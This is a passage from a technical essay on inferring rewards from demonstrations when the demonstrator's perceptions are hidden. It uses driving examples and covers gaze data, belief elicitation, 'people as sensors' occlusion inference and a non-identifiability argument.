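Task design largely explains how well these methods separate what a subject wants from what the subject perceives. The instructions fix the main goal, so the learner has to estimate only a few other costs. The subject repeats the task hundreds of times, and the experimenter can change one thing, such as the visibility of the target, while keeping everything else the same. Straub and colleagues warn that ambiguous solutions will arise with many more parameters.

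Detailed recordings also matter for estimating costs. *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions* describes a model of walking that was too slow to fit automatically, so the researchers adjusted it by hand. They had data only on where people stopped, and the model's stopping points changed little when they varied the costs over a wide range, so they had to set the costs by comparing the model's paths with paths from other experiments.

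More natural tasks can keep some of this control. *Computational elements of natural vision* discusses an experiment in which people watch two locations for events of uncertain duration and gradually learn when to expect them. Their eye movements depend on what they currently believe, as a pedestrian's do when checking a busy street, but the experimenter still sets the probabilities. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) addresses the problem of estimating both the controlled system and the controller's parameters.

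Sensory noise may not be a fixed property of a person, even in a laboratory, because people can look more carefully when more is at stake. Economists model this as rational inattention. As Rawat and Rust explain, the agent first chooses what to pay attention to, weighing the benefit of the information against its cost. A chapter of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* estimates an agent's utility and sensing costs together. If attention works this way, offering more money for accuracy changes the noise as well as the cost of a miss, and an experimenter who assumes a constant σ will misinterpret the result.

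The driver and the hidden pedestrian present a harder problem. A driver who is unsure whether someone is behind the van has a belief with two peaks, one for each possibility, and Straub and colleagues expect their bell-curve approximation to be inaccurate for such beliefs. A more flexible approximation could fix that, but it would still need the true state. Schultheis and colleagues could manage without a record of the hand's velocity because physics relates velocity to the positions they did record, but there is no equally reliable relation between a van and a pedestrian behind it.

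## Recording what the demonstrator perceived

A researcher who wants to know what a driver saw behind a van can try to record it instead of inferring it. A camera behind the windscreen could capture the pedestrian that the street recording left out, and an eye tracker could show where the driver was looking before braking. Such measurements can replace some of the assumptions about the demonstrator's sensor, initial belief or model of the world that other methods depend on. The main objection is that these devices record what was visible and where the person looked, but not what the person noticed.

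### Gaze in the observation function

Let g be the point the demonstrator is looking at. The observation function O(o|s) then becomes O(o|s,g), the probability of observation o when the state is s and the eyes are on g. The belief update keeps its form:

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',g) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

A driver looking in the mirror is almost as likely to see nobody on the kerb when a pedestrian is there as when the kerb is empty. The probability O(o|s',g) is then nearly the same for every s', so it cancels when the belief is rescaled, and the driver's belief about the kerb hardly changes.

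The cautious driver from the earlier example has a reward of −3 for braking and −20 for hitting a pedestrian, and puts the chance of a pedestrian beside a van at 30%. Suppose that if a pedestrian is at the kerb, the driver notices them 95% of the time when looking there and 10% of the time when looking elsewhere, and that the driver never sees a pedestrian who isn't there. The driver knows these figures and chooses by softmax with σ = 1.

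| | Eyes on the kerb | Eyes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's belief in a pedestrian after seeing nobody | 2% | 28% |
| Chance of braking after seeing nobody | 7% | 93% |
| Chance of braking overall | 34% | 93% |
| Chance that a driver who brakes has seen someone | 85% | 3% |

If this driver looked at the kerb before braking, the reason is usually a pedestrian; otherwise it is almost always caution. The average speed past vans could not distinguish these reasons. A driver who liked braking beside vans would brake equally often wherever they had looked, so gaze can also be evidence against that explanation, even though the recording still contains no pedestrians.

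Gaze data helps only if the learner uses it to model what the driver could see. A learner that treats gaze as one more recorded feature compares the log-odds of braking in the two columns and concludes that looking at the kerb lowers the reward for braking by 3.3 units. It infers that the driver dislikes braking while looking at kerbs, again mistaking an effect of what the driver could see for a preference.

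The example also assumes that the driver looks at the kerb equally often whether or not anyone is there. In real traffic, movement at the edge of vision draws the eyes, and a worried driver checks more often. So the learner needs a model of why people look where they do, because looking is an action that gathers information.

### Using gaze to infer rewards

Only a few studies use gaze to infer rewards, and they don't generally put it in the observation function. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, treat it as direct evidence about the reward:

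P(R|D,G) ∝ P(D|R) P(R|G)

D stands for the demonstrations and G for the gaze record. P(D|R) is the usual softmax likelihood. The last factor is a score that penalises a reward function for giving less weight to an object the person looked at for longer.

In one experiment, 20 people showed a robot where to put a ladle, and data from 16 of them were usable. The instruction was to place it either to the left of a red plate or to the right of a yellow bowl. The plate and bowl stood side by side with a gap between them, so both instructions led to the same spot and the action alone didn't reveal which one the person was following. In most conditions, people looked significantly longer at the object named in their instruction.

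Saran and colleagues then tested the inferred rewards on 100 simulated arrangements of the plate and bowl. With five video demonstrations, using gaze reduced the loss relative to the best policy from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl instruction and from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate instruction. The 67% improvement they report is the average of these two reductions, 93% and 42%. When people demonstrated by moving the robot's arm by hand, the improvement was 54%. These people often glanced at the gripper, and in a separate pouring task their gaze switched between objects 12 times as often as in the video demonstrations.

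Here gaze clearly resolves an ambiguity that actions leave open. But the learner could already see everything on the table and lacked the person's goal. The rule that people look longer at what matters to them would mislead a learner watching someone drive. If the driver watched the back of a van in case someone stepped out, the learner would give more weight to vans. Saran and colleagues leave for future work tasks that need search and planning.

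Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used gaze in a larger test of reward learning. They started with T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from pairs of recordings by giving a higher total to the one with the better score. To its training objective they added a penalty:

Σ g_i ln(g_i / f_i)

Here g_i is the share of the person's gaze that falls on part i of the image, and f_i is the share of the neural network's activity there. The penalty is large when the network has little activity in a part the person looked at. It doesn't apply directly to activity elsewhere, because people also use information from parts they aren't looking at.

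Agents trained on the resulting rewards scored higher in 15 of 20 Atari games. With 30 minutes of demonstrations, scores improved by an average of 390%, but the standard error was 204 percentage points because the gains varied widely between games. The gaze maps came from a network trained to predict human gaze rather than directly from the eye tracker. The test measured only game scores, so it doesn't establish that the inferred rewards were closer to what the players wanted.

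The learner can also treat eye movements as the behaviour to explain. *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) modelled people searching a photograph for an object. The state was a map of the viewer's beliefs about where things were, the action was the next place to look, and the learner inferred a reward for looking at each place. The model predicted search paths better than the alternatives it was compared with. However, its reward includes the value of gaining information, which a POMDP would keep separate from what the person wants.

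Outside robotics, López-Cardona and colleagues (2025) added gaze features to a reward model that learns to score language models' responses as human annotators would. These features come from a model that predicts eye movements on a text, according to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026). They may help the reward model process text as people do, but they don't record what a particular annotator read or skipped.

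### Using gaze to copy actions

Most machine learning studies of gaze use it to copy actions, without inferring a reward. But they have produced much of the available data, and they give some idea of how much information gaze contains.

Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded four people playing 20 Atari games for a total of 117 hours. The eye tracker's average error was 0.40 degrees, less than 1% of the screen size. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, because people take about a quarter of a second to react. In one recording of Breakout at normal speed, the player moved the paddle 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, after the frame that prompted the move. A learner that paired the move with the frame on screen at that moment would misidentify what the player was responding to, even though it had recorded everything the player saw.

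Adding a model of human gaze to imitation learning raised game performance by 115% on these data. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) had introduced a similar method, in which one network predicts gaze and passes its predictions to a second network that predicts actions. Saran and Short checked how much of the benefit came from gaze by giving the second network an extra copy of the plain image in place of the gaze input. This version still did better than ordinary copying, so part of the benefit came from the larger network. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) predicts gaze and actions together, for tasks that run in real time and can't pause for the demonstrator.

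Gaze may also help when a recording contains irrelevant details that mislead the learner. A car that learns from video shot inside the cab may learn to brake when the brake light on the dashboard comes on, since the light is on whenever the driver brakes. Researchers call this causal confusion. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by penalising a network for the squared difference between its activity across the image and a map of the expert's gaze. On 15 Atari games, this method beat plain copying by an average of 13%, and by 27% when the games also displayed the player's previous action as a misleading cue. In simulated driving, the gain was about 8% both on routes from the demonstrations and on routes with new weather and lighting.

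They also tested the penalty from Saran and Short, who had reported average gains of 95% over plain copying on normal games and 571% on games with a similar misleading display. In the new comparison, the gains were 1.4% and 0.8%, respectively. The two groups used different recordings and selections of games, so this isn't a strict replication, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how much gaze helps in Atari.

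Some of the best recent results come from robots. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded 1,200 demonstrations by people who controlled a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker. For training, they drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image at the point where the operator was looking. After training, a small network predicted that point from recent images and the instruction. Average success on six tasks rose from 26% to 56%, although towel folding barely improved.

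They also compared crosshair positions on a task in which the robot had to catch a rolling ball. The robot succeeded in 52% of attempts with the crosshair at the predicted human gaze point, 12% with it on the ball's current position, and 14% with no crosshair. Placing it where the ball was expected to be half a second later raised success to 38%. Much of the advantage of predicted gaze therefore probably came from people looking ahead to where the ball would be.

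A network that predicts gaze from the robot's own images adds no information that those images lack. Similarly, in causal confusion, gaze stops the learner from relying on the wrong part of an image but can't reveal a pedestrian who isn't in it. Success in these studies is therefore only indirect evidence that gaze would help with private observations. Following gaze too closely may also be a mistake. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a model that answers questions about images was less accurate when trained to follow all of a person's gaze than when trained to follow only part of it, and it was most accurate when gaze was a flexible guide.

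### Recording or sharing the demonstrator's view

A camera that shares the demonstrator's viewpoint can record details that gaze data lack. Drone footage omits the tail light of the car in front, but a camera behind the windscreen would record it. When the demonstrator is a machine, engineers can log its sensor readings exactly. A hospital could log which test results a doctor opened before choosing a treatment, but not what the doctor noticed at the bedside.

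Recordings of what the demonstrator could perceive usually contain more than the demonstrator took in. A learner given these recordings may therefore overestimate what the demonstrator noticed, but this is an easier problem than missing information the demonstrator had.

The other approach restricts the demonstrator to the learner's view. *Vision in Action* (2025) describes an "observation mismatch" between what a person sees when demonstrating a task and what the robot learns from. Its operators therefore see what the robot sees, and move its camera by moving their heads. Success rates were 45% higher than with cameras on the robot's wrists or chest, though this comparison tests the movable camera rather than the effect of removing the mismatch.

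A recording can also include head movements. *ActiveUMI* (2025) records the position and angle of the operator's headset as a sign of visual attention, so that the robot can learn to move its own head in the same way. *HALOMI* (2026) tested how much head movement matters for a humanoid robot that had learned from people. When the robot's neck was fixed, its success rate at moving a towel to a basket fell from 80% to 10%. It could often still pick up the towel, but then couldn't look for the basket. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) records the operator's gaze as well, and matches each gaze point to the camera image the operator was seeing at the time.

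The equipment used to give the demonstrator and learner the same view changes where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared several demonstration devices and found that those that put tighter restrictions on a person's body or vision draw their gaze towards checking the controls. An operator who can see only through the robot's camera may also do the task differently from someone using their own eyes and hands, so the learner gets a more complete record of what the operator saw, but the behaviour may be less natural.

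### Looking without noticing

People can look at something without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla into CT scans of the lungs, and some radiologists searching the scans for signs of disease looked at the gorilla without noticing it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews similar experiments, including some in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

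Expertise does not necessarily help people notice things. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid an image of a gorilla in fingerprints and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They suggest that experts filter out what is irrelevant to the task. If so, the probability of noticing something depends on the observer and their task, as well as on the scene and the gaze point.

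Drivers miss important things. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether they were safe to drive on. One in ten didn't report a child running towards the road, and more than half didn't report a person standing near the road.

Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, tested drivers at junctions in a driving simulator. In their first experiment, the screens sometimes went blank as the driver reached the junction, and the driver had to name the approaching vehicles. Across 270 such tests, the 30 drivers left out a vehicle 20 times in total, and 14 of those vehicles were motorcycles. Across three experiments, drivers failed to report between 13% and 18% of motorcycles, often after looking straight at them and sometimes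 while pulling out in front of them.

How long drivers had looked at the motorcycle did not affect whether they reported it, but they were more likely to leave it out if they had looked around more afterwards or if more time had passed. Robbins and colleagues therefore suggest that some drivers saw the motorcycle and forgot it. A learner that updates the driver's belief by Bayes' rule does not allow for forgetting, because a belief updated this way never loses information. The gaze maps in *GABRIL* roughly allow for memory by including where the player looked in earlier frames, with less weight on older frames.

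A learner can badly misestimate the reward if it assumes that the demonstrator noticed everything they looked at. Suppose a windscreen camera records every pedestrian, and the cautious driver looks at the kerb but misses 15% of the people there, while believing they miss only 5%. When they see nobody, they drive on 93% of the time, so they drive towards 14% of the pedestrians. A learner that assumes the driver noticed every pedestrian infers that braking for one is only ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.8 units better than driving on, when the true difference is 17. It therefore estimates the penalty for hitting someone at 4.8 instead of 20, and wrongly infers that the driver is reckless.

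People also notice things without looking at them. They see movement out of the corner of the eye, and they can attend to something they remember. Saran and Short conclude that gaze on an object is sufficient evidence that the object matters, but not necessary. The evidence on inattentional blindness suggests that gaze isn't always sufficient either. Sound is harder to account for, since a driver can hear a horn or siren from any direction and an eye tracker doesn't record it.

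Despite these objections, gaze still limits what the driver could have seen. In the example of the cautious driver, suppose that looking at the kerb reveals only 70% of pedestrians, instead of 95%, and that the driver knows this. The chance that a driver who brakes after looking has seen someone then falls from 85% to 45%. For a driver who brakes without looking, the chance stays at 3%, and it would rise only to 11% if peripheral vision revealed 30% of pedestrians instead of 10%. So a gaze record is much better evidence that the driver did not see something than that the driver did, at least for things that are silent and hard to see from the side.

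The learner can also use a measured probability of noticing instead of an assumed one. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) tracked drivers' eyes, then paused the drive and asked where the pedestrians and vehicles were. It counted an object as looked at if the gaze stayed within 2.5 degrees of its centre for more than 120 milliseconds. At 20 metres, 2.5 degrees is about 0.9 metres, so a driver looking at the edge of a van could count as having looked at a person standing next to it. Answers to such questions would show how often drivers can report what they have looked at, and a learner could build that frequency into O(o|s,g).

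Driver-monitoring systems aim to estimate what a driver perceives without asking. *MAAD* (2021) describes a model that takes video of the road and a noisy estimate of the driver's gaze, and estimates which parts of the scene the driver is aware of. *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses eye movements to score how well a driver perceives, understands and anticipates a situation. The scores correlate with driving performance, but this is weak evidence that they measure what the driver knows, because performance also depends on skill.

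### Asking people what they expect

Economists can find out what someone believes more directly, by asking them. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that choices alone are not enough to study decisions under uncertainty, because many combinations of preferences and expectations lead to the same choice. Economists usually address this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible because people trying to learn the true probabilities face the same difficulties as economists, who often fail to learn them.

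He gives the example of students deciding whether to stay in education. If they ignore their own ability when estimating how much education will raise their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

His other example is the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of a sum of money, and the second player can accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. Players often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign of fairness. Manski calculates the best offer for a player who wants only money and for one who also cares about the second player's payoff, under three beliefs about which offers the second player will accept. The table identifies each belief by the chance it gives that the second player accepts an offer of a quarter of the money.

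| Believed chance that an offer of a quarter succeeds | Offer by a player who wants only money | Offer by a player who also cares about the other |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | A quarter | Half |
| 33% | Half | Half |
| 25% | Half | Two thirds |

Four of the six players offer half, so the researcher can't tell from the offer alone who is fair. Asking the players what they believe usually resolves this. A player who offers half and thinks an offer of a quarter would succeed 75% of the time must care about the other player, while one who offers half and puts that chance at 25% must want only the money. At 33%, both kinds of player offer half, so the researcher would need to see another choice as well.

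Manski recommends asking people for probabilities. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people for the chance of events such as losing their job, becoming a victim of crime or making money on the stock market. A learner can use such answers instead of inferring the demonstrator's beliefs.

However, people may not have exact probabilities in mind, or may not report them accurately. Manski acknowledges this in a later article, from 2004, and suggests letting people give a range when they are unsure. The learner can then work out the reward for each value in the range. The cautious driver is indifferent about braking when the chance of a pedestrian is 15%, because the expected penalty for not braking, 0.15 × 20, equals the penalty for braking, 3. Suppose a driver with the same penalty for braking is indifferent about braking beside a certain van, and puts the chance of a pedestrian there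 at "between 10% and 30%". This driver's penalty for hitting someone could be anywhere from 10 to 30.

Surveys suit decisions that people think over for weeks, such as going to college, but a driver brakes too quickly to be questioned first. If the researcher asks afterwards, the driver may have forgotten or may make up a reason for braking. Asking during the task can change what people perceive. In the experiment by Robbins and colleagues, drivers who knew their memory would be tested looked at things for significantly longer at a time than drivers who didn't, although the two groups' driving didn't differ significantly.

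A person's stated beliefs also apply only to the situation in which they stated them. To predict what the person will do in other situations, the learner needs to know how they would form beliefs there. Manski's later paper recommends measuring how people revise their expectations after an unexpected event, which would provide evidence about how they update their beliefs as well as what they believe.

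## Inferring the hidden scene from behaviour when the preferences are known

A learner that already knows what drivers want can run the same equation in reverse. It holds the reward R fixed and treats the hidden part of the scene, h, as the unknown:

P(h | action, R) ∝ P(action | h, R) × P(h)

The first factor on the right is the driver's choice rule, and the second is the prior. An autonomous car could use this to learn about a pedestrian it can't see by watching a driver who can see the pedestrian, much as people worked out where the unseen food carts were by watching one person walk.

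Suppose the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 10%, and that drivers slow down 90% of the time if a pedestrian is there and 20% of the time if not. When one driver slows, the weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a pedestrian and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for no pedestrian, so the probability of a pedestrian rises to 0.09/0.27, or 33%. Each driver who slows independently multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

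| What the car observes | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One driver slows | 33% |
| Two drivers slow independently | 69% |
| One driver slows and a second merely copies the first | 33% |
| One driver passes without slowing | 1.4% |

The rates of 90% and 20% represent the drivers' preferences. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, they imply that slowing is worth 2.2 units more than driving on when there is a pedestrian and 1.4 units less when there isn't. The cautious driver from the earlier sections would brake at any probability above 15%, so seeing one car slow would be enough to make that driver brake.

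### Learning the costs first

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, use inverse reinforcement learning to learn drivers' costs from demonstrations. They then hold those costs fixed and update the autonomous car's belief about the hidden scene from what nearby drivers do. This method, which they call social perception, can also show that a road is clear. If cars keep turning left across a lane that the autonomous car can't see, the lane is probably empty.

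In their simulation, a human-driven car blocks the autonomous car's view of a crossing pedestrian. A planner that ignored the possibility of a pedestrian braked hard once the pedestrian came into view, but failed to yield. The planner with social perception prepared to stop as soon as the human driver slowed. When there was no pedestrian, a conservative planner slowed anyway, while the planner with social perception kept its speed because the human driver did. But this is a single simulated scene, in which the human driver has a clear view and no other obvious reason to slow.

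The learning step assumes that the demonstrators perceived the scene perfectly, and it works only if the recordings contain what they reacted to. A learner trained on the street recordings that omit pedestrians would conclude that drivers brake beside half of all vans whether or not anyone is there. It could then infer nothing about pedestrians from a braking car, which would make the second stage useless.

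### People as sensors

It is also possible to skip the reward and count how often drivers do each thing in each situation. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, do this with an occupancy map, which divides the road into cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. A laser scanner fills in the visible cells. For a hidden cell m, the driver's action a supplies the evidence:

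P(m | a, sensors) = P(a | m) × P(m | sensors) / P(a)

The actions are ten typical pieces of driving. A clustering algorithm finds them by grouping moments according to the distance to the crosswalk and ten samples each of speed and acceleration from the last half second. The learner then counts how often each piece occurs when a given cell is occupied and when it is free. These counts depend on both what drivers want and what they notice, so the method assumes that new drivers resemble the recorded ones in both respects.

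Five people each drove towards a crosswalk in a simulator for about an hour, producing 1,440 encounters. In half of them, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop and crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow, or stood at the roadside. Afolabi and colleagues trained the driver model on a fifth of the data. They scored each map by how far its occupied and free cells lay from the matching cells in the true map, so lower scores are better. Maps that used the driver model scored 0.169 on average, compared with 1.085 for a standard map that ignored the driver.

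That is a large improvement over a weak alternative, since the standard map has no information about the hidden cells. The biggest gain, from 1.863 to 0.218, came at the start of the trials, when drivers had had little time to react. Some of it presumably came from the distance to the crosswalk, which by itself suggests where a pedestrian might be. The drivers also had to hold a steady speed of 10 to 15 miles per hour if they could, which removed most other reasons for slowing. On most streets, pedestrians appear in far fewer than half of encounters. With a prior of 50% instead of 10%, one slowing car in the example above would give a probability of 82%.

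Results on video from real streets were mixed. Here the learner estimated a pedestrian's location rather than whether one was present. When the driver had stopped, the model gave the true location a probability of 0.257, four times the 0.064 from a uniform guess. The probability was 0.080 when the driver was decelerating and 0.002, far worse than guessing, when the driver was moving fast. Afolabi and colleagues explain that little can be inferred from a constant speed without more context, and that the data contained relatively few such cases.

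### Combining several drivers

A driver may hold a constant speed on an empty road or in flowing traffic, and averaging those two scenes gives a map that matches neither. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) therefore keeps the possibilities separate. Its neural network takes one second of a driver's movement and assigns a probability to each of 100 latent classes, which it learns during training. Each class corresponds to a complete map of the 20 by 30 metre area ahead of the driver. For a driver at constant speed, the two most likely classes might represent an open lane and a lane full of cars.

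The method combines maps from several drivers using evidential theory, which distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. If a driver's map gives a cell a 70% chance of being occupied, the method assigns 0.665 to "occupied", 0.285 to "free" and 0.05 to "don't know". It then multiplies the assignments from different drivers, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. If two drivers' maps each give the cell a 70% chance of being occupied, the combined estimate is 82%, and with four such maps it is 95%.

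Itkina and colleagues tested this on real traffic at a junction without signals. The data show the junction from above, so the researchers could work out what each car could not see and compare the inferred map with the truth. In the test set, each of 578 cars was treated in turn as the autonomous car. The table gives the share of hidden cells that each method classified correctly.

| | People as Sensors, extended to several drivers | New model, evidential theory | New model, simple averaging |
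|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden cells | 68% | 72% | 72% |
| Free cells | 68% | 72% | 72% |
| Occupied cells | 83% | 66% | 69% |

The overall gain comes from the free cells, which make up nearly all of the hidden area. The new model missed about a third of the occupied cells, while the older method missed a sixth. Itkina and colleagues attribute this to areas beside the drivers, where the older method tends to predict "occupied". For a car about to pull out, though, missing a vehicle is a more serious error than marking free space as occupied. The network's separate possibilities do contain useful information, since overall accuracy rose to 77% when Itkina and colleagues counted the best of its three most likely maps.

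Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, used this inference to help a robot move through crowds. In simulation, the robot avoided collisions about as well as one that could see everyone, and they also ran the system on a real robot. But the six simulated people all followed the same collision-avoidance rule, so none of them ever stopped for an unrelated reason, such as reading a message.

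More recent work shows that the problem remains hard in ordinary traffic. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier model, SceneInformer, on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. At settings chosen for high sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 2% of the points SceneInformer marked as occupied really were. It often predicted one hidden car at many neighbouring points. Their own model matches each real car to a single prediction during training. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this raised the score from 0.27 to 0.40 in the least obstructed scenes and from 0.18 to 0.28 in the most obstructed, allowing errors of up to 2 metres.

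Those scores don't isolate what the model learned from other drivers' reactions. Some of the hidden cars had been visible moments earlier, so the model could find them by extending their paths. In one of two example scenes, both models missed a car that had never been in view.

### Slowing for some other reason

All of these methods depend on knowing why drivers slow down. Drivers also brake out of caution, to make a turn or because they are using a phone, and to the learner this looks like a response to a hazard. The resulting error is the reverse of mistaking a response to a hazard for a preference.

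Suppose the driver in the first example is cautious and slows 60% of the time when nobody is there. After this driver slows, the correct probability of a pedestrian is 14%, but a learner that assumes the usual 20% still infers 33%, so it brakes when it doesn't need to. A driver absorbed in a phone may slow equally often whether or not a pedestrian is there, which leaves the correct probability at 10%. Such a driver may also fail to slow for a pedestrian, and the learner then takes the lack of a reaction as a sign that the road is clear, which is much more dangerous than braking unnecessarily.

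Turning is easier to handle, because the learner can include it as a possible explanation of the driver's behaviour. In *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021) infer a driver's destination and the hidden scene together. For each combination of the two, their algorithm compares the cost of the best possible route with the cost of what the driver did. A larger difference makes the combination less likely.

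For example, suppose half of drivers are about to turn, and they slow 90% of the time whether or not there is a pedestrian. Drivers going straight slow 90% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 5% of the time when there isn't. If a learner sees a driver slow and assumes the driver is going straight, it puts the probability of a pedestrian at 67%. A learner that considers both destinations puts the probability of a turn at 87% and of a pedestrian at only 17%.

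Hanna and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated driving. In one scene, a learner that ignored hidden obstacles assigned high probability to the wrong destination. In two scenes with nothing hidden, a learner that was certain of the wrong destination inferred an obstacle that didn't exist. The joint method's estimated probability of an obstacle rose at first, then fell back to the prior once the driver's destination explained the behaviour.

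The algorithm can consider only the destinations and hiding places on its list, and it needs two route plans for every combination. With two destinations and ten places that might each hide a car, that makes 4,096 plans. A driver who slows because of a phone fits none of them well, so the learner may infer a hidden car because that is the least bad explanation.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes a test scenario that relies on this kind of elimination. A vehicle on the main road stops for some time at a junction. Its driver doesn't seem to intend to turn, and no traffic is visible ahead, so the autonomous car infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the stopped vehicle's path and turns left through the gap. If the driver had instead stopped to answer a phone, they might start moving again just as the autonomous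 car pulled out.

### Copied reactions

When one driver slows because another did, a learner that treats the two reactions as independent counts the same evidence twice. Partial copying also causes this error. If the second driver in the first example copies the first driver half the time and otherwise reacts independently, the correct probability after both slow is 44%, but the learner infers 69%.

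Drivers in a queue may not provide independent evidence about what is hidden. In one scene from Itkina and colleagues, four visible drivers have stopped while a hidden car passes, and the method combines all four into a high probability that the hidden area is occupied. One of them is behind two of the others and may have stopped only because they did. The conclusion is correct, but the probability may be higher than the evidence justifies. Simple averaging avoids this problem, since the average of four 70% estimates is still 70%, and in their tests it did about as well as evidential theory. Hanna and colleagues suggest using the belief inferred from one vehicle as the prior for the next, which also double counts evidence if the second driver was copying the first.

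Afolabi and colleagues watch only the nearest driver, which avoids counting copied reactions as separate evidence. But that driver may be reacting to the brake lights of the car in front and have seen no pedestrian. A better approach is to model who can see whom. If a driver in another lane brakes before the first car's brake lights come on, that is separate evidence. A driver directly behind the first car who brakes a second later adds little.

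Long lines of cars may be harder to learn from. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) model information that reaches people only after others have relayed it with errors. In their model, a receiver who is even slightly unsure of the error rate cannot learn from long chains, however many independent sources there are. A reaction passed back from car to car is similar to a relayed message, and an observer would rarely know exactly how often drivers brake without cause.

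### Pooling many drivers

Personal preferences average out over many drivers if the learner knows how common each preference is. A learner that watches enough drivers then doesn't need to know which are timid and which are bold. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) makes the same point about people choosing between two products. If people judge quality correctly and differ only in taste, the share who choose each product reveals its quality, provided the observer knows how tastes are distributed.

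Observing many cars averages out differences between drivers, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the average driver. Suppose the hazard stays in place, like a broken-down car round a bend, and the learner still assumes that 90% of drivers slow when there is a hazard and 20% when there isn't. If 40% of drivers in a new district slow on a clear road, the learner will still reach the right answer after enough cars. If more than 58% do, seeing more cars will make it more certain of a hazard that isn't there. For example, if 60% slow at the bend with no hazard, the learner puts the probability of a hazard at 18% after ten cars, six of which slow, and at 99% after a hundred cars, 60 of which slow.

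*Learning about informativeness* (2024) cites two results from economics on people who learn from one another's choices. Bohren and Hauser show that learning survives minor errors in people's models, but Frick, Iijima and Ishii show that a small misunderstanding of other people's preferences can ruin it. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), such a failure can happen when people choose from a continuous range of actions, because small misperceptions can compound as each person learns from others, until beliefs become extreme. Drivers who choose their speed partly by watching other cars are in a similar position, so a learner should be most wary of pooling evidence from them in dense traffic, where it has the most drivers to observe.

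According to *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), which *Learning about informativeness* cites, treating other people's information as slightly worse than it is can help. A car could give each driver's reaction less weight than the recorded rates would justify, although this wouldn't correct a large error about how often drivers slow on a clear road.

Pooling evidence across drivers also takes time. A hundred cars may pass a breakdown before someone clears it, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is in the road for a few seconds, and perhaps only one or two drivers can see them.

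## Can behaviour alone separate rewards from private observations?

Every method described so far needs information that a record of behaviour doesn't contain. Two short proofs show that no amount of behaviour can replace this information. One changes the demonstrator's beliefs and adjusts the reward to compensate, and the other introduces a private signal that indicates which action the demonstrator should take.

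### Trading beliefs against rewards

Let p(s) be the probability that the demonstrator gives to hidden state s before observing anything, and u(s,a) the reward for action a in that state. After observation o, the best action is the one with the largest value of

Σ_s p(s) O(o|s) u(s,a)

Bayes' rule also divides this sum by the overall probability of o, but that number is the same for every action. Now take any other prior p' that gives every state a positive probability, and define a new reward:

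u'(s,a) = u(s,a) × p(s) / p'(s)

If p' and u' replace p and u in the sum, p'(s) cancels and the sum doesn't change. So the two demonstrators rank the actions identically after every observation, although they have different beliefs and rewards. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives this substitution for choices that people make before observing anything. Even a learner that knows the sensor, has a record of every observation and knows what the demonstrator would do after each one can't tell the two demonstrators apart, and the learner in the driving example has much less information.

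Suppose an anxious driver thinks there is a 10% chance of a hazard behind a van. This driver loses 100 by hitting the hazard and 1 by braking. A calm driver puts the chance at 1%. To get the calm driver's rewards, the formula multiplies the anxious driver's by 0.1/0.01 = 10 when the hazard is present and by 0.9/0.99 = 0.909 when it is absent. The calm driver therefore loses 1,000 by hitting the hazard, and loses 10 by braking if the hazard is present and 0.909 if it is absent. When either driver looks, they see a hazard 95% of the time if there is one, and never see one that isn't there. The table gives both drivers' expected losses.

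| What the driver has seen | Anxious: driving on | Anxious: braking | Calm: driving on | Calm: braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
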